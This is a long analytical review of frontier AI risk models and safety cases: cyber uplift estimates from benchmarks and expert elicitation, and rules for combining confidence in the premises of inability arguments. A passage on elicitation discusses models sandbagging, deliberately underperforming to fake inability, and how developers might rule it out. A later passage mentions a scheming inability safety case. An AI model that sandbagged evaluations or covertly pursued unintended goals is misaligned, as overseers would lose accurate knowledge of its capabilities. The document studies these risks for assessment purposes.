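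An outside expert reviewed each baseline. To test this safeguard, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario, and the expert leaned towards the original figure each time. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the team had warned him that some values might be false, and he described a figure raised from 70% to 90% only as "a little high".

### Asking experts what a benchmark score implies

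The team looked at about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities for which companies had offered rewards. The team picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each. It then asked experts to suppose that a given task was the hardest an AI model could reliably solve, and to estimate how likely the attacker would be to complete a particular step with that model's help.

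The experts' answers to this question turn a benchmark score into an estimate of risk. The question is difficult because they have to infer from a hacking puzzle how useful the AI would be in an attack on a real company. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, though several of the scenarios depend on it.

The experts answered through a modified Delphi procedure, in which they made estimates privately, discussed their reasons as a group, and then estimated again without having to agree. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each question, each participant gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within the range. Ten factors at five capability levels required 50 sets of answers per expert in each round.

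Because this took so much work, the nine experts covered only one scenario, the ransomware attack on a small company. For the other scenarios, the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts with different backgrounds. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

To save further effort, the team did not ask about any step that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI. AI can improve each of these steps only slightly, but the improvements compound. Five steps at 85% have a 44% chance of all succeeding, so an AI that made all five certain would more than double the attacker's chance of success, and the risk model would leave out this increase.

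The team combines the estimates in a Bayesian network, which is a directed acyclic graph like the graph of capabilities in a safety case. Each node has a probability distribution that depends on the nodes with arrows leading into it. Here the arrows start from the benchmark scores, so setting the scores determines the distributions of the attack steps, the number of attackers and the other factors.

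The last step is Monte Carlo simulation. In each of many rounds, a computer draws a random value for every factor from the distributions fitted to one expert's answers, then calculates the annual damage. Using a single expert per round keeps that person's generally high or low estimates together. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is, given the experts' uncertainty about each factor.

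### What the nine models found

Murray and colleagues found that the best AI systems of autumn 2025, which solved about 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimates were higher still for a hypothetical AI that solved everything in both benchmarks. None of the four factors was the main cause of the increase in every scenario. The team deliberately left out scenarios in which it expected AI to make little difference, so the seven-in-nine share can't be applied to cyberattacks in general.

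The estimated damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The team also found a technical cause. The simulated experts' ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline.

A narrower range can lower the average even when the best guess rises. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the team uses a distribution with the mean

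(lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline estimate is 100 attackers, with a range from 50 to 600 and a mean of 175. A simulated expert then thinks that AI will raise the number to 110 and gives a range from 90 to 130, for which the mean is 110. The expert expects more attackers, but the calculated mean falls by 37%.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, though they think the results can help with relative and directional questions, such as which risks to tackle first. But the narrow ranges can change the direction of a result as well as its size. In the eight scenarios without human estimates, even the finding that AI raises or lowers the risk needs checking against the ranges it is based on.

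In the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts', but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Underestimating all three quantities by 70% would make the total 37 times too low, which helps explain how the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

The human experts also disagreed with one another much more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Part of the reason may be that a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. One expert gave a figure with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. Some experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group's average, as they should if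 they respect their colleagues' judgement, but others barely widened theirs.

The team found that the simulated experts' estimates varied less than the human experts' did, and that the simulated experts sometimes estimated a lower risk from an AI that could solve harder tasks. No data exist that could show which group was closer to the truth. Simulated experts can agree because they share a good understanding of the problem or because they are the same AI model in five roles.

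### Conditioning on the previous step

When experts estimate the chance of success at a step, the team asks them to assume success at the previous one. The exact rule requires more:

P(all steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

The shorter condition is exact if success at a step implies success at all the earlier ones. For example, if step 3 counts as a success only in an attack that has already completed steps 1 and 2, then assuming success at step 3 includes assuming success at the other two. Murray and colleagues defend the shorter condition by arguing that every step is necessary, so an attack that fails one step fails as a whole, but this is not quite enough to make the condition exact.

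Without that condition, the error can be large. Suppose each step of a ten-step attack succeeds 90% of the time on the easy half of targets and 30% of the time on the hard half. An expert treats each step as a separate exercise, which an attacker can attempt even after failing earlier ones. The first step then has a 60% chance of success, and each later step has a 75% chance given success at the step before it. Multiplying these gives 0.6 × 0.75⁹, or 4.5%, for the whole attack.

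The true chance of passing all ten steps is 17.4%. An attacker who has passed nine steps is almost certainly on an easy target and has nearly a 90% chance of passing the tenth, but the shortcut estimates that chance from the ninth step alone.

The experts may well have pictured an attack in progress, and if so, this error does not arise. It is harder to be sure because the catalogue's objectives have no fixed order, an attacker may return to the same one several times, and each expert had to give a single probability covering all of those occasions.

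The team points out that every estimate also assumes a particular benchmark score, which accounts for some of the dependence between steps. The score reflects the AI's skill, and a more capable AI helps at many steps at once, but it doesn't reflect differences between targets.

### Routes nobody listed

A Bayesian network can include a "leak" term, the chance that an attack succeeds by a route the modeller did not list. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity but acknowledge that they may have missed some routes.

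If listed and unlisted routes are independent, the total chance of success is

1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − chance by the listed routes)

A leak of 5% raises a listed chance of 30% only to 33.5%, but it raises a listed chance of 1% to about 6%. Setting the leak to zero therefore matters most when the estimated risk is low, which is also when a developer would most like to rely on the risk model.

Omitting the leak, the chance that an attacker succeeds by an unlisted route, can overstate uplift. If AI raises the chance of success by the listed routes from 1% to 3%, the risk appears to triple. With a 5% leak that AI does not affect, the total rises from about 6% to 7.9%, an increase of about a third. However, if AI mainly helps attackers find new routes, the leak grows and the risk model leaves out the most important change.

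The estimates may already include some of the unlisted routes. When experts judge a broad step as a whole, they can consider methods that nobody has written down. Murray and colleagues recognise that dividing a step too finely loses this knowledge, so they leave some steps broad, particularly for state attackers, whose methods are often unknown. As a result, two experts who give the same number for a broad step may have different attacks in mind.

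### What the simulated interval leaves out

The simulation varies the values of the factors but not how they are combined. If the ten-step attack above had precise estimates for every step, the simulation would produce a narrow interval around 4.5%, and the true figure of 17.4% would lie far outside it, however long the simulation ran.

The simulation also leaves out random variation from year to year. Each round calculates the expected damage for one set of values, so the spread of results shows only how uncertain the team is about the expected damage. Suppose the team knew for certain that an attack causing $100 million of damage succeeds on average once in ten years. Every round would then give an expected damage of $10 million a year, and the simulation would show a 0% chance of exceeding $50 million. But in any one year there would be about a 10% chance that the damage reaches $100 million.

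For this reason, the simulation supports a statement such as "we are 90% confident that the expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion", an example from Murray and colleagues. Their other example, a probability that the annual damage will exceed a given amount, would require a second layer of simulation that varies the outcomes as well as the factors. They name this as a possible extension and say that extreme losses need separate modelling.

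They also claim that ranges and Monte Carlo simulation let them reach overall conclusions with high confidence, even though combining many uncertain claims is difficult in safety cases. This is partly true, because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose ten factors multiply, and each could be too high or too low by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, a typical range for the product is a factor of about nine either way. If all ten factors were off by the full amount in the same direction, the product would be off by a factor of more than 1,000.

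However, errors with a common cause do not cancel. Murray and colleagues warn that weak elicitation would make every risk model that uses the scores underestimate the risk. They say this possibility, which they have not yet included, could outweigh all the other parameters.

High confidence is also easy to reach when the conclusion is vague, such as 90% confidence that the damage lies between $1 million and $100 billion. To show that the damage stays below a particular limit, a developer still needs premises about the structure, the elicitation and the listed routes. The simulation is a good way to combine uncertainties about numbers, but it doesn't make those premises more likely to be true. If an assessor gives the premises an 80% chance of all being true, a 90% result from the simulation guarantees only 72% confidence in the conclusion.

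### Counting what an attack costs

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) focuses instead on the attacker's resources, and argues that the main danger is a sharp drop in those needed for stages that used to require rare skills or a lot of time. The team studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack. They then looked for bottlenecks in these, using records of past breaches and experts' estimates of the relative resources required. According to Murray and colleagues, a stage counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attacker's total resources.

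An attack's total cost is the sum of its steps' costs, whereas its chance of success is the product of the chances of its necessary steps. If four steps cost $50,000, $30,000, $15,000 and $5,000 (invented figures), halving the cost of the first saves a quarter of the total. Making the last one free saves only 5%, and it isn't a bottleneck under the 10% rule.

A cheap step can be the one that usually fails. Suppose the fourth step works one time in ten, the other three always work, and the attacker has to start again after each failure. If an attempt costs $100,000, a success costs $1 million on average. An AI that raises the fourth step's chance of success to one in two cuts this to $200,000, even if each attempt still costs the same. An assessor who looks only at each step's share of the budget would miss this, so it is safer to consider both a step's cost and its chance of success.

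Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges aimed at the bottlenecks. It solved 11, including four of the 28 medium challenges and one of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded most often at avoiding detection (40%) and least often at exploiting vulnerabilities (about 6%). The researchers concluded that the model could not enable breakthrough attacks, and that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and at a larger scale.

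That conclusion applies to a model that is now old, and the testers allowed it only 30 commands per challenge, which may have held it back. The method is also meant to produce a score for the reduction in costs, but a 40% success rate is not enough to work out how much money or time an attacker would save. Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities partly because this avoids converting time, money and knowledge into one unit, though they accept that costs may give a simpler idea of uplift.

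Irregular's *Offense at Scale* describes the danger as AI making the hardest parts of an attack cheap enough to use broadly rather than selectively. More people will then try, so the number of attackers rises along with their chance of success. Considering costs draws attention to this link, which can be missed when the factors are treated separately. Murray and colleagues do not model it.

Suppose AI is equally likely to help a lot, giving 400 attackers a 40% chance of success each, or only a little, giving 100 attackers a 10% chance each. If each attacker tries once, the expected number of successes is the average of 160 and 10, which is 85. Multiplying the average number of attackers by the average chance gives 250 × 0.25, or 62.5, which is about a quarter too low. The team also assumes that defenders do not respond to better attacks, which pushes the estimate up.

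### When AI models outgrow the benchmark

The mapping from score to risk works only while AI models of different ability get different scores on the benchmark. This is quickly becoming less true of Cybench, where GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in May 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 55% by autumn 2025.

Once an AI model solves every task, the mapping assigns the same estimate to it and to every stronger model. That estimate was also made for a weaker system, because Murray and colleagues asked their experts to imagine an AI that mostly fails at anything harder than the task in question. For an AI that can do much harder tasks than the last one, the estimate is at best a lower limit, and even that assumes the score reflects real skill rather than answers seen in training.

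The team could extend the curve beyond its last point, where no expert has made estimates, or switch to a harder benchmark, which would require the experts to make their estimates again. Murray and colleagues report that one risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work, so the mapping may be out of date soon after it is finished. They chose benchmarks partly because uplift studies and red teaming become obsolete with each new AI model, but a benchmark loses that advantage once it is saturated.

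SaferAI has since begun applying the method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The same arithmetic applies, but the baseline is harder to establish because attacks are so rare that their absence provides little more than an upper limit on the risk. Murray and colleagues also expect to find fewer people who know both AI and biology. They cite Luca Righetti, who asks how much the risk of a deliberately caused epidemic would rise if AI enabled an additional 10% of science students to carry out a difficult laboratory task. An uplift study could measure that 10%, so experts would not have to infer it from a benchmark score.

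Cybersecurity offers better chances to test such a risk model. One of SaferAI's models predicts that when AI can solve all of BountyBench, skilled criminal groups will each carry out substantially more attacks that both encrypt and steal a victim's data. Murray and colleagues think the increase should be large enough for companies that track attacks to notice. They will have reason to revise their estimates if it doesn't appear, though better defences could also explain its absence. Even if attacks do increase, AI may not be the only cause, since attackers' habits and the available AI models are changing at the same time.

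## How quickly does doubt add up from the premises to the conclusion?

A simulation can show how uncertainty about numbers affects a risk estimate. But an inability claim also depends on premises that are assumed true in the simulation, and moderate doubt about each one can leave little confidence in the conclusion.

### The premises of an inability claim

Balesni and colleagues list four assumptions behind any inability argument that relies on tests. The assessor has identified every capability that could lead to the harm, the tests cover all of those capabilities, the tasks are realistic enough to predict behaviour outside the test, and the testers have brought out something near the model's best performance. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, have a similar list of three, because they combine coverage and realism into one question: whether the test tasks are good stand-ins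 for the dangerous ones. Neither list includes correct scoring, although METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol varied more than twentyfold with the treatment of cheating. Adding it makes five premises, shown here with invented confidences:

| Premise | One way it could be false | Confidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assessor has identified every practical route to the harm | An attacker uses a method that no expert considered | 0.90 | 0.10 |
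| The tests cover every capability those routes need | Testers skip a skill that is expensive to test | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| The tasks are realistic | A real attacker has tools that the test leaves out | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Elicitation was sufficient | The model would do much better with different software | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| The scoring was right | The grader records real successes as failures | 0.95 | 0.05 |

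The first premise is hard to support because there is no agreed procedure for showing that a list of routes is complete. Barnett and Thiergart think assessors might be able to show this for misuse, where they need to find only the routes that malicious people could find. They think it may be much harder for a model acting on its own, which might find routes that humans miss.

Testers can leave gaps in coverage if failure on the existing tests strongly predicts failure on the missing ones, but Balesni and colleagues warn that this link is often unclear. Barnett and Thiergart require that success at the test task be necessary for success at the dangerous one. If a model can cause the harm without the tested skill, failing the test is no evidence that it can't cause the harm. One overlooked way to cause the harm can therefore make several premises false together.

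Part of the elicitation premise is that the model is not deliberately underperforming, or "sandbagging". Balesni and colleagues describe three ways to support this assumption. Developers can argue that the model is incapable of sandbagging, monitor it for signs that it intends to, or train it on examples of excellent performance on nearly identical tasks. A model that has learned to do those tasks well should have difficulty faking inability on the real test.

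The training argument assumes that the model cannot resist the training, that the examples come from a source at least as capable as the model, and that they show an approach that suits the model. For example, a model that solves physics problems best by running simulations may do worse after training on purely mathematical solutions. The elicitation premise, which the table puts at 0.85, is therefore the conclusion of a smaller argument, as are most premises in a real assessment.

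### Two rules for combining confidence

The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and assessing safety cases. Its users first check that the argument is logically sound. They then look for "defeaters", reasons why some part of the argument might be wrong, and assign probabilities only after dealing with these. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) gives two rules for working out confidence in the conclusion from those probabilities.

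The first rule multiplies the confidences:

confidence = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

Multiplying the figures for the five premises gives 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.95, or 0.56. This is exactly the chance that all the premises are true if they are independent, or if each figure is conditional on the premises before it. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the second condition normally holds, because an assessor judges each claim in a context where the rest of the case is true. It is reasonable to tell assessors to do this, but an expert who hasn't been told to may not assume that the tasks are realistic when judging elicitation.

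The second rule subtracts the sum of the doubts from one. It follows from what makes an argument valid. If true premises guarantee a true conclusion, the conclusion can be false only when at least one premise is false. Writing d for the doubt in each premise,

P(conclusion false) ≤ P(at least one premise false) ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

The second inequality holds because the sum counts a case more than once when several premises fail in it. Therefore

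confidence ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

In the example, the uncertainties of the premises add up to 0.55, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.45. The philosopher Ernest Adams established that in any valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. He set out this result in *A Primer of Probability Logic* (1998).

To see why the two rules differ, imagine 100 equally likely possibilities, with the five premises false in 10, 10, 15, 15 and 5 of them. If no two premises are ever false together, 55 possibilities contain a false premise. The other 45 contain none, and 45 is the sum-of-doubts figure. If the premises fail independently, some possibilities contain more than one false premise, so about 56 contain none.

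The choice of rule can determine whether an authority accepts the inability claim. An authority that required only better than even odds would accept it under the first rule but not under the second. If it required 95% confidence, it would reject the claim under both.

When the doubts are small, the two rules nearly agree. For n premises with the same doubt d, the product is (1 − d)ⁿ, which equals 1 − nd plus terms that are tiny when nd is small. The second rule gives just 1 − nd. In this table, the first figure in each cell is the product and the second comes from the sum of doubts, with zero in place of any negative result:

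| Number of premises | Confidence 0.99 in each | Confidence 0.95 in each | Confidence 0.90 in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.59 / 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.60 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0 |
| 20 | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.36 / 0 | 0.12 / 0 |
| 50 | 0.61 / 0.50 | 0.08 / 0 | 0.01 / 0 |

When confidence is multiplied across the premises of a large argument, the result is low even if the evidence for each premise is excellent. Bloomfield and Rushby consider an argument in which every claim rests on four others, and the assessor is 99% confident in each item at the bottom. The product of these confidences is 0.96 with one level, 0.85 with two, about 0.5 with three, and 0.07 with four, when the argument rests on 256 items.

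Adams's theorem covers only valid arguments. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), an earlier statement of the method, recommends the sum of doubts for reasoning steps that are not deductive. In such a step, the conclusion can be false even though every premise is true, so the doubt in the conclusion can exceed the sum of the stated doubts. The 2022 report has a better remedy, which is to write down the missing premise and treat it like the others. For the inability claim, the missing premise might be that the testers made enough runs to rule out bad luck. At a confidence of 0.95, this sixth premise lowers the product to 0.53 and the figure from the sum of doubts to 0.40.

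### Seven parts of a cyber safety case

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied both rules to a fragment they developed from Goemans and colleagues' cyber safety case. Nobody can test a model on kinds of cyberattack that do not exist yet, so that safety case relies partly on monitoring after release. The fragment concerns the claim that the developer will need at most seven days to detect a new kind of attack and take the AI system offline.

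Three steps support the claim. Each has some evidence and a side-claim, which states a condition that the evidence depends on, such as that an emergency drill resembled a real emergency. A further side-claim states that the steps follow one another without delay. That makes seven parts:

| Part of the argument | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
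| Detect the attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Revise the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Take the system offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| No delay between the steps | – | 0.8 | 0.80 |

Multiplying the last column gives 0.17. The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the second rule gives −0.5, which Barrett and colleagues round up to zero. They chose all seven inputs for illustration and do not present the fragment as a strong argument, so neither result is evidence about a real AI system. The zero means that the rule no longer guarantees any confidence in the claim, which could still be quite probable.

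The chance of at least one failure equals the sum of the doubts when no two failures can occur together, and the second rule's bound holds however the premises depend on each other. Barrett and colleagues explain this rule incorrectly, writing that the equality holds when the failures are independent and that the bound assumes independence. With the five premises above, the total doubt is 0.44 if failures are independent and 0.55 if they never coincide.

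This does not affect their arithmetic, but a reader who believed the explanation would discard the bound where it is most useful. Barrett and colleagues point out that all three steps may depend on the same budget, staff and research. The sum of doubts, unlike the simple product, needs no justification in that case.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, returned to the fragment and offered such a defence. Each step builds on the one before, so they read the second figure as the chance of timely revision given detection, and the third as the chance of timely removal given both. On that reading, which fits the wording of the steps fairly well, the product is exact. (They get about 0.22 because they leave out the 0.8 for delays.) Whether 0.56 is a conditional probability depends on what the person who supplied it was assuming, and the figures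 in this example don't estimate anything real.

### Does a more thorough argument score lower?

Under either rule, each extra premise that is at all uncertain lowers the result. Barrett and colleagues consider this a weakness, because a safety case with more claims may simply be more thorough.

However, stating a premise that the argument already relied on does not weaken the argument. With the invented confidences, an assessor who uses only the four assumptions of Balesni and colleagues gets 0.59, while one who uses all five premises gets 0.56. The first figure is higher because the assessor treats the scoring as certainly right, so the second is more accurate.

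The objection is stronger when someone uses these figures to compare developers. A company that lists three premises at 0.9 each reports 0.73 for its conclusion, and one that lists six reports 0.53. A regulator who ranked them by these figures would reward the first for leaving premises out. A common list of premises would reduce that incentive, though companies could still overstate their confidence in each one. Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, and that outside experts review the justifications. For high-risk systems, they propose stopping development unless the reviewers judge the assumptions very probably true.

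Adding intermediate steps can also raise confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software. For one of the less critical levels, developers may argue in a single step from the program code to the high-level requirements. For more critical software, they must also include a set of detailed requirements in between, which takes more evidence. If an assessor has 0.80 confidence in the single step but 0.95 in each of two smaller steps (invented figures), the longer argument gives higher confidence, at 0.90.

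The calculated figure may not reflect the benefit of better reasoning, so Bloomfield and Rushby let the assessor multiply the result for any step by a factor f, or replace it. They suggest raising the result when a strong theory supports the step and lowering it when doubts remain. They expect reasonable estimates to lie between the results of the two rules, but applying a factor above one to the product puts the estimate outside that range.

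Adjusting the product upward can be legitimate, because it can be too low when premises share a common cause or when the conclusion is true despite a false premise. But a small factor can change the verdict. If a developer needed 0.60 and had calculated 0.56, a factor of 1.08 would be enough. Barrett and colleagues call these adjustments ad hoc and subjective, and recommend constraints on them or at least a written justification. Publishing the figure before and after the adjustment would take little effort and show readers how much the result depended on it.

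By December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended either rule for general use. Both rules give very low confidence for large arguments and take almost no account of how the claims support the conclusion. Their new method uses different formulas for different kinds of reasoning. For instance, independent lines of evidence for the same claim can raise confidence instead of lowering it. Where the supporting claims apply to separate situations, the assessor takes a weighted average of the confidence in each. If the assessor is 90% confident of safety in a situation with 60% of the risk, 95% confident in one with 30%, and 80% confident in everything else, which has the remaining 10%, the average is 90.5%.

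Averaging would be a mistake for many inability claims. Suppose there are three routes to a harm, and for each the assessor is 90% confident that the model cannot complete it. The average, 90%, is the chance that the model cannot complete a route picked at random. The inability claim is true only if the model can complete none of the three, and if the routes are independent, the chance of that is only 73%. The five premises in the first table are also all necessary, so the newer method does not justify averaging them.

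### Whether to use numbers at all

Bloomfield and Rushby advise caution about the absolute value of any calculated confidence. Different people give different figures for the same evidence, and Bloomfield and Rushby think their two original rules probably give figures that are too low. They note that modern aircraft are safe and reliable, even though such calculations would give rather low confidence in them. They attribute this partly to aircraft control systems, which are highly redundant and correct small errors within a few cycles.

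The aircraft record is a weak reason to raise a low figure for an AI model. An inability argument is supposed to hold without any safeguards, so nothing in it compensates if the model has the dangerous capability after all.

Comparisons are more dependable than absolute values. Barrett and colleagues consider two doubts about their fragment: some past attacks of a new kind went unnoticed for weeks, and managers under pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure. They suppose that resolving the first doubt would raise one confidence from 0.6 to 0.85, and that resolving the second would raise another from 0.8 to 0.9. The product of the confidences would rise from 0.17 to 0.25 in the first case and to 0.20 in the second, so by this measure detection deserves attention first.

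Under the product rule, errors in the other five inputs do not change this ranking, because those inputs multiply both results equally, although the final figure depends on all seven. With the sum of doubts, the rounded result is zero before and after either improvement, so the assessor has to look at the totals to compare the two options.

Many people who work with safety cases want no numbers in them. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively. Some doubted that anyone could reduce the qualitative information behind a claim to a single reliable figure. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods of calculating confidence and got implausible results from every one by altering the inventors' own examples. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their new method avoids these failures, but this is the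 designers' own assessment.

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes "Baconian probability", which replaces a conventional probability with a count of how many known doubts, or defeaters, the developer has resolved. A score of 4|5 means that four of five are resolved. The count avoids false precision, and readers can see when a case rests on a search that found very few doubts. But the method does not define how much confidence should rise with each resolved doubt, and the unresolved one may be the one that matters. For example, resolving four doubts about scoring does not compensate for an unresolved doubt about elicitation.

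Verbal estimates of probability can also mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that during planning for the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. They also cite the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, when engineers had serious concerns about how the rubber seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty. A number might have helped in the first case and a verbal explanation in the second, which is a reason to publish figures together with the reasoning behind them.

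### Layering

The US Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report on pre-war intelligence about Iraq's weapons described a different failure, which it called "layering". The committee found that in a few significant instances, analysts had built assessments on earlier judgements without carrying forward the uncertainty in those judgements.

Suppose analysts are 80% confident in one judgement, 80% confident in a second if the first is right, and 80% confident in a third if both are right. The chance that all three are right is 51%. An analyst who treats the first two as facts will report 80%, and a reader who sees only the last assessment can't notice the error.

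Multiplying would not have been enough to correct the Iraq assessments. The committee also found that most of the major judgements overstated the underlying intelligence or lacked support in it, so the analysts would probably have started with figures that were too high. But if they had given a figure at every layer, readers could have seen how much the later judgements depended on the earlier ones, and which to question.

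Doubt can accumulate when AI developers use one verdict to justify the next. For example, Anthropic's verdict on Sonnet 5.5 depends on its verdict on Opus 5.5, which depends in part on its verdict on Mythos 5.1. If an assessor were 85% confident in the Mythos 5.1 verdict and 90% confident in each of the two comparisons linking it to Sonnet 5.5 (invented figures), this line of argument would support the Sonnet 5.5 verdict with only 69% confidence. Anthropic published no figure for its confidence in the Mythos 5.1 verdict, so readers of the later summaries cannot tell how much doubt it added to the later verdicts.

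## How certain must each step be for the verdict to stand?

An assessor can also start from the verdict and divide the doubt it may carry among the premises. Under the sum-of-doubts rule, n premises with equal shares each get

doubt per premise = (1 − required confidence) ÷ n

Under the product rule, each premise needs a confidence equal to the nth root of the required confidence. Barrett and colleagues worked out both for their seven-part fragment about detecting a new kind of attack and taking the AI system offline. To reach 95%, every part needs 99.29% under the first rule and 99.27% under the second. The number of premises matters far more than the choice of rule. This table uses the sum of doubts:

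| Confidence required in the conclusion | Each of 3 premises | Each of 7 premises | Each of 20 premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96.67% | 98.57% | 99.50% |
| 95% | 98.33% | 99.29% | 99.75% |
| 99% | 99.67% | 99.86% | 99.95% |

The illustrative confidences in the fragment ranged from 60% to 90%. Barrett and colleagues expect 99.3% to be extremely difficult to reach for any claim in the fragment. They add that the fragment is only a small part of a full safety case, and that even 95% may be too low where the possible harm is severe.

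If one premise is less certain, the others must be more certain to meet the same overall requirement. A 95% requirement allows five percentage points of doubt in total. If the evidence about elicitation supports only 97% confidence, that premise uses three of those points. Splitting the remaining two evenly among the other six premises means each needs about 99.67% confidence.

It makes sense to leave the most doubt where it costs most to remove. If halving the doubt in a premise always doubles the cost of supporting it, the cheapest division gives each premise a share proportional to the square root of its cost. A premise that is four times as expensive to support as another then gets twice as much doubt. (This comes from minimising the sum of k ÷ d over all premises, where k reflects a premise's cost and the doubts d have a fixed total.)

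### Choosing the required confidence

The 95% needs a justification of its own. One possible starting point is a risk tolerance, which Murray and colleagues define as a predefined level of risk that an organisation, a regulator or society considers acceptable. If a correct verdict carries no risk,

allowed doubt = accepted chance of harm ÷ chance of harm if the verdict is wrong

Say a developer accepts a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe in a year, and estimates that a wrong "not reached" verdict would have a 2% chance of leading to one. It can then accept a 5% chance that the verdict is wrong. If a wrong verdict would have a 20% chance of leading to a catastrophe, the developer can accept only a 0.5% chance of error, and each of seven premises must be about 99.93% certain.

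Developers seldom publish the figures for this calculation. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they mostly use capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk, without stating how likely or how severe a harm they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework a score of 16% for setting a risk tolerance. OpenAI had defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, but had not explicitly linked its thresholds to that definition.

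Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro has a similar gap. It argues that the model cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found no analysis of how much confidence the claims needed. The reviewers made their own estimate from the severity of the harm, the model's exposure to situations where it could cause harm, and people's ability to control it, and concluded that the case called for a high level of rigour.

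### Confidence in a claim and the rate it contains

A 0.7% doubt in a premise is different from a 0.7% success rate, though the two are easy to confuse. Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a forecaster who predicts a sunny day and whose forecasts of sun are right 19 times out of 20. That 95% describes how reliable the forecaster is, not how sunny the day will be. Similarly, "the model completes step 4 in fewer than 10% of attempts" is a claim about the model, and the assessor's confidence in that claim is a separate number.

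If the model never succeeds, the number of runs needed to support such a claim is

N = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − rate)

which gives the 3/N rule when the confidence is 95% and the rate is small.

| Claim about the success rate | Runs for 95% confidence | Runs for 99.3% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 48 |
| Below 0.7% | 427 | 707 |

Showing with 95% confidence that a step's success rate is below 0.7% takes about 430 runs without a success, while showing with 99.3% confidence that the rate is below 10% takes 48. An assessor who confuses the required confidence with the success-rate limit could do hundreds of runs that the argument doesn't need. Raising the confidence takes fairly few extra runs here, but it protects only against results that are misleading by chance.

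### Tracing a failure back to its causes

In fault tree analysis, engineers start with an unwanted "top event" and trace it back to its root causes, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025). An event tree goes the other way, from one initial event to its possible outcomes. A fault tree joins the causes with AND and OR gates. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), engineers can use the finished tree to estimate probabilities and identify "minimal cut sets", which are combinations of failures that are just enough to cause the top event.

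In a fault tree, the top event is that the argument for "not reached" fails. An OR gate joins the seven premises because one false premise is enough to cause that failure. Each premise is therefore a minimal cut set by itself, which is why each has to be so certain. If a premise has a second line of evidence, the argument fails at that point only if both lines are wrong. Two independent lines at 91.5% confidence each are as good as one at 99.3%, since 0.085 × 0.085 is about 0.007. Two teams that test a model with the same software don't provide independent evidence, because both could get the wrong result by overlooking the same technique.

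A tree for the harm itself has different cut sets, which are the routes an attacker could take. Suppose one route needs steps 1, 2 and 4, and another needs steps 1, 3 and 4. To show that the harm is out of reach, the assessor only has to show that each route is blocked at one step. Strong evidence that nobody can get past step 1 with the model's help would be enough, whatever the scores on the other steps. Equally strong evidence about step 2 would rule out only the first route.

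### How wrong would the steps have to be?

When success rates decide the verdict, the assessor can work out how large an error would reverse it. Take an invented chain with rates of 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.25. The product is 0.02, and the developer's limit is 0.05, so the verdict is "not reached". It would be wrong if the true product were at least 2.5 times as high. If all n rates are too low by the same proportion, the factor for each is

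(limit ÷ product)^(1/n)

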